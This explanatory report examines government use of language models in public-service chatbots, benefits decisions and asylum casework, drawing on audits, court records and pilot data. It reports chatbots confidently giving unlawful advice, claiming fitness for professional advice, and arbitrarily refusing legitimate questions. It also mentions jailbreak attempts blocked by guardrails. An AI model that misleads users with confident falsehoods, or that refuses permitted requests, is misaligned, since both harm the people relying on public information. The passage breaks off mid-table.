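# Government use of language models for public information, benefits decisions and asylum decisions: accuracy, rights and accountability

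## What do governments use language models for, and what is at stake?

A large language model is a computer system that writes text in reply to a prompt, using patterns it has learned from large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Public agencies now use them to answer questions about government services, summarise case files, and draft or recommend decisions on individual claims. Many of the people affected depend on the state for their income or protection from persecution.

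*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about public services, reports more than 70 million interactions with AI chatbots at the US tax, social security and disease control agencies, with use at several agencies growing fivefold or more in a year. That total does not separate chatbots that run on language models from older, scripted ones, so it does not show how much of this use involves language models.

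### How a language model works and how it goes wrong

A scripted chatbot uses rules to match keywords in a question to a reply that somebody wrote in advance. It may pick the wrong reply, but it cannot make up an answer, as the UNC School of Government explains in *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*. A language model composes each reply afresh. It calculates how likely each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it, and repeats until the reply is complete. Much of the time the likely continuation is also true, because it appeared often in the training text, but the procedure itself does not check whether a sentence is true.

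In this report, a fabrication is a statement in a model's output that its sources do not support. Many writers call this a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrications to two stages of a model's development. While a model learns from text, it cannot tell true from false where the facts follow no pattern, such as the opening hours of a particular benefits office, so some errors are statistically expected. Later, developers tune and compare models with tests that reward guessing.

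Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and zero from admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better choice however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would be better only when *p* was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to change their scoring, and think that adding more tests for hallucination would not solve the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts this account, under which more training data alone will not remove the problem, but notes that the analysis does not experimentally separate the model's inability to retrieve a fact from its incentive to answer anyway.

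An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the model's summary or answer leaves out. It can be harder to spot than a fabrication. Every summary drops most of its source, and a model keeps what summaries usually keep, which may not include an unusual detail that decides the case. If a summary of a long interview leaves out one sentence about a second arrest, every statement in it may still be true. Similarly, if an answer to a member of the public lists only two of the three conditions for a benefit, some people who don't qualify will apply. For this reason, Liu and colleagues give no credit in their benchmark for partly correct answers.

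### Three roles, and the person in the loop

The harm a mistake can do depends on where in the process a government uses the model. When a model answers the public's questions, its output does not directly affect anyone's entitlement. For example, GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, writes its answers from government web pages. But a person who believes a wrong answer may still miss a deadline or never apply.

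A language model is closer to the decision when it prepares material for a caseworker, meaning a person who advises on, prepares or decides individual claims. The UK Home Office has two such tools for asylum cases. One summarises the claimant's interview, and the other searches official material on conditions in the claimant's country. The official still makes the decision, but partly using facts the model selected, and a claimant who never sees the summary cannot correct it.

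A model has the greatest effect when it drafts or recommends the decision itself. Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals drafts a ruling from the hearing record, and a human referee then reviews it.

Agencies usually describe the second and third of these uses as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the model's output before it takes effect. That person can be a reviewer who reads the whole file and forms a view before looking at the draft, or one who has a few minutes, sees only the summary and must explain every disagreement to a supervisor. Only the first reviewer is likely to notice that something is missing.

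### Benefits claims and asylum claims

To decide a benefits claim, an agency applies detailed rules to facts and documents. For the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, the agency has to establish who lives in the household, what they earn and what they must spend. It collects payslips, bills and bank statements, and works out whether the household qualifies and for how much. Some questions require judgement, such as whether a worker left a job for good reason or whether a false statement was deliberate. But most of the facts are documented, so a second official can check them.

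Wrongly refusing benefits denies a claimant money for food and rent. The agency can pay arrears if the claimant wins an appeal, but this does not reverse an eviction, and some people never appeal. If the agency also alleges fraud, the claimant may owe far more than the benefit was worth.

Refugee status determination, in which a state decides whether a person is a refugee or needs other international protection, relies on much less evidence. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is a person outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People who flee rarely carry proof that they meet this definition. The decision-maker therefore interviews the claimant, checks whether the account is consistent, and compares it with country information, which consists of official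 and other reports on conditions in the place the person left.

The exact words of an asylum claimant's account are therefore important. If a model's summary mentions only one of two arrests the claimant described, the second can look invented when the claimant mentions it at a later hearing, and the model's omission can then count against the claimant's honesty. A wrong refusal can lead to the claimant being returned to imprisonment, torture or death. An appeal can prevent that only if it succeeds before removal, and no later remedy is equivalent to the back payment of wrongly refused benefits.

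### Three failures of older automation

Governments automated benefits decisions long before language models existed. Three of the resulting scandals left a detailed official record, and none of the three involved sophisticated software.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), pointed out that this was obviously flawed because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains. A student might earn A$13,000 in half a year of work,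 then study on benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaging would assign that student A$500 in every fortnight of the year, and so produce an overpayment that never happened.

The person then had to disprove the debt. The government treated anyone who did not supply enough information as owing the money, and took it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and approved A$475 million in new compensation. The scheme had continued despite legal advice that averaging was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions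 rejecting it. A Royal Commission called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the Prime Minister of Australia in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments over minor paperwork mistakes. The scandal brought down the government, as I-CONnect's *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* recounts. Repayment was all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for €10 might have to repay €10,000. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, told the Dutch press that the law did not require the tax office to take this approach or the courts to approve it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

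Software was used earlier in the process. The tax authority used data on dual nationality for automatic classification in its risk system, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of European data protection fines. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). This evidence suggests that the system helped to choose whom to suspect, while officials and judges imposed the ruinous consequence.

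By the end of 2025 the state had recognised as victims 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation. This count leaves out children and former partners, who have separate schemes. It also reflects a compensation policy that the ministry itself describes as generous. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the ministry acknowledges questions about possible overcompensation.

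From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' records and claims, and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, the system found fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that there had been no intent. The system then demanded repayment with a penalty, intercepted tax refunds and triggered the seizure of wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty. Grant Bauserman received one for $19,910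 and lost his tax refund before the agency accepted that he had been eligible, as the Supreme Court of Michigan recounts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

An early review of 22,427 Michigan unemployment cases overturned 93% of the fraud findings (Associated Press, 2017), a figure that critics still repeat. The complete review, which covered 49,910 people, overturned a smaller share. According to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. That is about 44,000 false findings of fraud, although some people had more than one. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud. The state later agreed to pay $20 million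 to settle a class action (State of Michigan, 2022).

The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence that human review halved the error rate, since the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest. Even 44% is a dreadful error rate. The court record helps explain why it was so high, as staff could make fraud findings by applying the same "logic trees" as the computer. They also worked from the same bad figures. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, a shortcut much like Robodebt's. A consultancy had advised Michigan to let the system recommend and an examiner decide, but under its plan an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have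 needed a manager's approval.

### What changes with language models

Under a rule-based system such as Michigan's MiDAS, two claimants who ticked the same boxes at least got the same result. A language model's output varies with the wording of the prompt, and may vary even when somebody repeats the same prompt. The UNC School of Government advises local governments to ask a chatbot the same question several times before buying it, to see whether the answers differ. In casework, two people with the same facts can receive different treatment because one of them wrote more fluently. This flexibility also has a benefit, because a language model can at least process an explanation such as "I thought the form meant take-home pay", whereas MiDAS could not work out whether a claimant had meant to deceive.

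A language model also has no written decision rule to inspect. MiDAS's logic trees were clear enough that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, objected to the ones on fraud, according to a later opinion in the Cahoo case by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. His superiors ignored him, but because the logic was readable, a court could later identify the exact step that treated a failure to respond as fraud. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule that a lawyer could strike out. An agency can publish the instructions it gives the model, but they don't fully determine the output, so the agency has to find errors by testing outputs case by case.

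Finally, a language model's false statements are as well written as its true ones. Developers tune models partly on the ratings of human judges, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this trains models to sound confident even when they are uncertain. MiDAS's notices accused people of intentional deception without giving the agency's reasons, and a careful reader could see that the reasons were missing. A language model would supply plausible reasons, specific to the claimant but possibly false. To check them, the reviewer would have to go back to the file, which is the work the agency hoped to avoid.

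## How does a government chatbot produce an answer?

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's main website, GOV.UK, started work on GOV.UK Chat in 2023 and opened it to users of the GOV.UK mobile app in 2026. GDS has published test results, design decisions and most of the code, so outsiders can follow much of the process. It keeps its instructions to the model private because its tests showed that publishing them would help an attacker, according to GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*.

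The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. Without retrieval, the model would answer from its training text, which may be out of date. Whenever a department publishes or edits a page, software updates the collection of pages that the system searches, so GDS does not have to retrain the model when a rule changes.

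### From question to answer

*GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), gives the example question "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?" A good answer has to combine guidance from the tax authority (HMRC), the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. Most of what follows comes from the official transparency record for the version GDS tested in October 2025 and from a technical account by GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, is by GDS's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

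Ordinary software first scans the question for personal data such as a phone number, an email address or a 16-digit card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user. The question about the baby contains none, so a language model checks it for a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick the system into producing harmful or inappropriate text. The Government Digital Service (GDS) calls such filters guardrails. The jailbreak guardrail returns only a pass or a fail, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

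The model also sorts the user's message by its apparent purpose, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify. The question about the baby is clear enough for the chatbot to go on to the search.

GDS prepares the material for that search in advance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. GDS removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. It splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A second model, Amazon's Titan, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, and the search picks out the passages whose lists are closest to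 the question's. A question containing "just had a baby" can therefore lead to a passage about maternity pay that contains none of those words. The system then adjusts the ranking by type of document, to favour current and relevant guidance.

The answer depends heavily on this search because the model is supposed to use only the passages it receives. If the search misses a passage containing an exception, the answer can agree with every passage retrieved and still mislead the user. Some information is not in the collection at all. According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot has no access to other official websites (such as the Office for National Statistics site), departments' own online services, or the details people give when they apply for something. It can explain who qualifies for a benefit, but it cannot look up what has happened to the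 user's claim. It also did not use HMRC's detailed manuals during the first public pilot, according to *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) by the accountants' institute ICAEW.

The model then receives the question and the selected passages, along with instructions to write in GOV.UK style, cite the pages it uses and ignore what it learned in training. These instructions make fabrication less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model still writes by predicting likely words. When the guidance covers only part of the question, GDS wants a partial answer that points the user to the nearest relevant page.

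Before the user sees anything, another call to a language model checks the finished answer against rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice, political rhetoric, tone and quality. If the answer breaks a rule, the system withholds it. None of GDS's published descriptions mentions a step that compares each statement in the answer with the retrieved passages, so an answer that leaves out a condition for free childcare could well pass.

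The user then sees the answer with links to the pages it draws on. Under the heading of human review, DSIT's record names the user as the person who can check those pages. Human review therefore depends on a member of the public, who may have asked the chatbot because the guidance was hard to understand. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users thought answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, while others were confident that they would spot any mistake. After GDS's designers rewrote the warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate.

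### Two suppliers and two public pilots

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its 2023 prototype chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and invited 1,000 people to try it. GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the replies useful, but that accuracy fell short of what it expects of GOV.UK. The team also saw a few fabrications, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

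The first public pilot, in November 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The Government Digital Service (GDS) linked to the chatbot from selected GOV.UK pages for businesses and admitted people from a waiting list (GDS, *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). By July 2025 the chatbot had moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to a design note (GDS, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models*, 2025). A minister told the House of Lords that GDS chooses models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). Claude runs inside Amazon cloud accounts that GDS controls, and Anthropic cannot see the questions.

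In the second pilot, a smaller group of iPhone users tested the new version inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the main results of both pilots.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Began | November 2024 | October 2025 |
| Model supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
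| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-answer pairs, marked by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools, including a language model, mark the answers. They rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore includes omissions as well as false statements, but GDS has not published the proportion of each.

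GDS also does not state how many answers each percentage is based on, or whether both come from the same set of questions. The web pilot recruited people from business pages, whereas the 90% covers every topic, and the model, the search and the instructions all changed in the meantime. The error rate more than halved, so the chatbot has probably improved a good deal, but these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the new supplier.

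GDS also says that the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but it gives no scores for those assistants. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", as quoted in Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. GDS's account of the pilots includes no test of human advisers on the same questions.

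Users tried to jailbreak the chatbot 508 times across the two pilots, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that its guardrails stopped every attempt. That count presumably includes only the attempts GDS recognised. According to DSIT, the government's AI Security Institute tested the system by attacking it and found it resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

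In the app survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey had only 45 responses, so each figure has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. Both figures are close to those from the 2023 prototype, so there is no sign yet that better accuracy has made users happier. Slow replies may be part of the reason, since answers took 10.7 seconds on average and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster ones.

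### What 90% accuracy means for 10,000 questions

If the chatbot answered 10,000 questions, 1,000 of the answers would be inaccurate at 90% accuracy, compared with 2,400 at the earlier 76%.

The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions, meaning those that GOV.UK guidance covers. Of 10,000 such questions, it would answer 8,800 and leave 1,200 unanswered. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions answered, which seems likely, about 7,920 of those answers would be accurate and 880 inaccurate. So about 79% of people with an in-scope question would receive an accurate answer. Both rates matter because a developer can raise accuracy simply by making a chatbot decline more of the hard questions.

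Neither rate measures how much harm the errors do. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are inaccurate. Of those, 980 each cost the user £5 worth of time, and the other 20 each lead somebody to miss £2,000 in support. The minor errors cost £4,900 in total and the serious ones £40,000, so 2% of the errors cause 89% of the loss. Fixing 500 of the minor errors would raise accuracy from 90% to 95% but reduce the loss by less than 6%.

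Serious errors probably won't affect all users equally. Public Sector Network points out that an answer can give the general rule correctly but leave out the exception or threshold that changes what it means for a particular person. Someone with irregular earnings or a recent change in immigration status may be more likely to need that exception than someone with a regular job and a simple household, and is also more likely to depend on the money. GDS would have to publish accuracy by topic and by seriousness of error to show whether this is happening. Tax is among the most popular topics, and the tax publisher Ross Martin has already urged caution in *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*.

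### Asking back, refusing and answering faster

GDS considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one. By contrast, according to Kalai and colleagues, test scoring teaches language models to guess. But GDS's approach also turns away some people whose questions the guidance could answer. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, describes a review of 200 real question-answer pairs from a retrieval-augmented chatbot connected to all GOV.UK content. When one user asked for the State Pension age, the chatbot replied that it had no specific information and offered a link, although the answer for most people was 66.

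Kowalczyk argues that a chatbot should often find out what the user needs before it tries to help. GDS had seen the same problem in the web pilot, where some people received no answer because the chatbot could not confidently answer their questions as phrased, so it added clarifying questions. Users have to send an extra message and wait again, but this is a minor inconvenience if the alternative is an answer about the wrong benefit. GDS has not published the answer rate from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

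The filter on finished answers involves a similar compromise. In 2024 the Government Digital Service (GDS) considered running a separate model check for each rule, which would have made it easier to see why an answer failed but would have taken longer and cost more. It chose a single combined check, partly to meet the pilot's deadline, according to its *Output guardrails* (2024). The team noted that complex instructions might make the check less reliable, and that false alarms would block good answers.

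GDS also tested streaming, which shows users an answer while the model is still writing it, as most consumer chatbots do. People liked it. But the current filter checks the complete answer, so with streaming a user could read and act on the first sentences before the filter found a fault in a later one. In March 2026 GDS was still considering streaming and expected to have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

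Correcting a known mistake is harder than it was with older, scripted chatbots, whose owners could rewrite the faulty reply and be sure the mistake was gone. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because its chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every change has to work across all of them. If the mistake comes from the guidance itself, the department responsible can rewrite the page, which also helps people who never use the chatbot.

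### Launch and next steps

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS reported that the chatbot performed as well as it had in the app pilot.

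The GOV.UK app had more than 230,000 active users in mid-March, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026), so only about 3% of them had tried the chatbot. It received around 300 questions a day. According to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), the government hopes to relieve call centres, some of which take about 100,000 calls a day, and DSIT believes the chatbot could handle up to half of those calls.

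The number of inaccurate answers could grow quickly if the Government Digital Service (GDS) extends the chatbot to the website, which it planned to start testing later in 2026. The website averages 85 million visits a month, according to *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (GDS, 2026). If one visit in a hundred led to a single answered question, the chatbot would produce 850,000 answers a month, about 85,000 of them inaccurate at the present rate. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, August 2026) still described the tool as experimental and referred to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". By GDS's own strict measure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is not a small risk, though many of those answers may be only slightly incomplete.

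In December 2025 the Government Digital Service announced that it was exploring ways for the chatbot to handle simple transactions, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and to pass users on to a department's own staff. At present, a user who doubts an answer can open the linked page before acting on it. If the chatbot fills in and submits a form, somebody has to check the details first, because a wrong statement about income could lead to an overpayment that the agency later demands back.

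In September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot built with Google that searches more than 29,000 official sources. It answers questions about benefits and eligibility but could not file applications at launch, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

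## How often do chatbots give wrong information about government services?

The British government itself reported the 90% accuracy figure for GOV.UK Chat. Independent evidence about official chatbots is more limited, and much of it comes from reporters who were looking for mistakes. This evidence shows that serious errors have reached the public, but seldom how common they are. Controlled tests have measured error rates, but for general assistants such as Gemini and ChatGPT rather than agencies' own chatbots.

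### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 (in September according to the city's auditors, in October according to most press reports). It was part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together on one website. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. The city promoted it as a way to learn about regulations and avoid fines.

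Five months later The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, tried it with questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2024) reports several answers that would have led a business to break the law:

- Landlords did not have to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal form of rent assistance. In fact, New York City forbids landlords to turn tenants away because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family also lives in.
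- A restaurant could refuse cash. A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept it.
- Employers could take their workers' tips. They cannot, although they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage.

New York City's chatbot also told Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the chatbot also suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it told customers.

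Many of the people these answers put at risk were not using the chatbot. A landlord who believed the answer on vouchers might eventually face a penalty, but the tenant would lose the flat straight away and probably never learn that a chatbot was involved. User complaints would therefore leave out much of the harm.

The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. One Markup reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten other tests of the same question by Markup staff all produced the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, later asked the chatbot The Markup's question about rental assistance and got the right answer. Some variation is normal with language models, and the city may also have changed the system between tests. Either way, an official who checks a chatbot by asking each question once learns little about the answers later users will get.

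The Markup did not report how many questions it asked, and it concentrated on subjects where a mistake would matter, so its findings cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They are still damaging because the questions were basic. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website had the correct rule on rental assistance, though perhaps not on the pages that the chatbot searched.

### Warnings and restrictions

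When The Markup first tested New York City's chatbot, its page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". A small note warned that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of The Markup publishing its story, the city put up a more prominent warning, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). The page now described the chatbot as a beta product and advised users to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice.

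Users would have struggled to follow these instructions. The chatbot often gave answers without links, and when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. A business owner would also probably have little use for an answer about employment law except as advice.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. He accepted that it was "wrong in some areas", as Offenhartz reports, but argued that developers improve a new technology by releasing it and letting users find the problems. This works for faults that users can recognise, but a restaurant owner who asks whether she may refuse cash doesn't know the answer, so she is unlikely to report a wrong one.

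The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025, it expanded the chatbot beyond business rules to cover the information used by 311, the city's general information service.

### What the city's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). By then the chatbot's refusals were a large part of the problem. City staff had analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had not answered 23 of them. Five of the 23 were about childcare, and another was about who the mayor was.

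Small changes in wording affected the chatbot's answers. The auditors got nothing useful when they asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but changing the ending to "5 year old kid" produced a detailed reply. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. A question about business waste failed the first time and succeeded the second, with no change in wording. The restrictions may have reduced the number of false answers, but they also made the chatbot reject legitimate questions more or less arbitrarily.

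The city's technology office disputed the audit and claimed accuracy of over 95% with almost no fabrications. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The rates differ because the technology office divided by the number of prompts recorded in one column of its weekly report, while the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked. In a hypothetical case where users ask 100 questions, the system records 90 of them with a response, and 86 responses are accurate, the accuracy rate would be 96% of recorded prompts but 86% of questions.

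The city's rate also left out answers that its reviewers had labelled "Room for Improvement". GOV.UK Chat's markers fail an answer that covers only part of the question, so its percentages are not directly comparable with New York's. The weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some themselves by asking a few simple questions, which gave them another reason to doubt the report.

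The auditors and the city also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down 70 times, with 50 of those clicks negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the city put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The city's figure counts everyone who clicked nothing as content. The auditors' figure is not a fair estimate for all users either, since annoyed people are probably more likely to click.

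Early in 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible saving while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down, after more than two years online. The city had known for nearly 22 months that the chatbot gave unlawful advice.

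Malaysia took a faulty chatbot offline more quickly. In August 2025, its government released a test version of its MyGOV app, with a chatbot that used a locally developed language model still in training. *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense* (Wong, 2025) describes an afternoon of trying it. The chatbot named the wrong ministers for several departments and identified a senior civil servant as a Filipino actor. It also gave 1 July 2022 as the start date for two measures the government had only just announced, a RM100 aid payment and a cut in the price of petrol. The chatbot was offline by that evening. Wong asked too few questions to estimate an error rate, but ministry staff could have asked the same questions before the launch.

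### What other official audits have measured

National auditors have started to examine chatbots but have published very few tests of their accuracy. The clearest test is in the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). The auditors asked Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, six tax questions, and it answered two accurately. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six accurately.

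Six questions are too few for a firm conclusion. By a standard calculation, two correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy between about 10% and 70%, and five out of six with one between 44% and 97%. The weaker result came from Charlie, which uses older, rule-based technology and does not generate its own text, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains. The better result came from tools that the government does not run. The agency also has a separate generative chatbot, which it planned to expand from 6,000 to more than 18,000 web pages by early November 2025, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The auditors' result for Charlie cannot be used to judge that chatbot's accuracy.

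The same audit gives more information about staff than about the chatbot. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres and asked up to five general questions in each. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of the questions on individual taxes, 56% of those on benefits and 54% of those on business taxes. In a sample of recorded calls about individual taxes, staff accurately answered 93% of the questions callers asked about their own accounts. A chatbot with no access to personal records can answer only general questions, which staff handled worst. It may therefore be an improvement on the phone line even with a high error rate.

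As in New York, the agency's own figures were higher than the auditors'. It had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% every year since 2019. The Auditor General of Canada rechecked a sample of business tax calls, all of which the agency's evaluators had passed as accurate and complete, and found that 90% were accurate but only 50% were complete.

In the United States, the tax service's inspector general (TIGTA) examined the chatbot that helps people with overdue tax. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy, although officials had credited it with reducing phone calls. It identified 29 insufficient responses and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot could not handle. These counts do not measure how often the chatbot fails. Because the chatbot gives preprogrammed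 replies, many of the faults were of kinds that predate language models, such as broken links. The Spanish version did not let people type a question (TIGTA, 2026). The IRS has begun to correct the problems.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers a far larger service, which served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025. Automation, including a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, or roughly half of all callers served, up from about 300,000 a month the year before. The auditors confirmed that the agency had counted its calls and waiting times correctly, but did not check whether the chatbot's answers were right. The agency counts a call as handled even if the caller hangs up with a wrong answer from the chatbot. Its satisfaction survey doesn't cover these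 calls, because it goes only to callers who spoke to an employee.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers how the IRS manages AI in general. It reports 126 active uses in June 2025. The public can read about only 61 of them, because the other 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or research projects exempt from it.

### A controlled test of ten models

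Researchers can measure error rates properly if they write the questions in advance and know the right answers. CitizenQuery-UK, by Neil Majithia and colleagues (2026), does this for questions about British government. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier benchmarks each cover one country and one level of government, so they cannot show whether a model that is accurate about national rules is also accurate about local ones. Their own benchmark, CIVI, covers federal, state or provincial, and local services in Canada, the United States and Australia.

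Three experts selected 576 pages from official websites, 16 for each combination of country, level of government and subject (public order, economic affairs, health or social protection). Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote questions based on each page, each with eight possible answers, one or more of them correct. Many of the wrong answers were real rules with a detail changed, such as a deadline or an income threshold. Two researchers checked all 4,354 questions against the source pages and kept 4,097.

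One question is about how to get a criminal history check in Australia. The correct choices are applying through an accredited body and applying through a police agency. A model scores zero if it picks only one of these, or if it picks both and adds a third choice.

The ten models could search the web in up to three rounds and open ten pages. For comparison, five people answered 150 of the questions with a search engine and no time limit.

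| | Fully correct answers | Share of questions on which the model searched |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 92.7% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62% |
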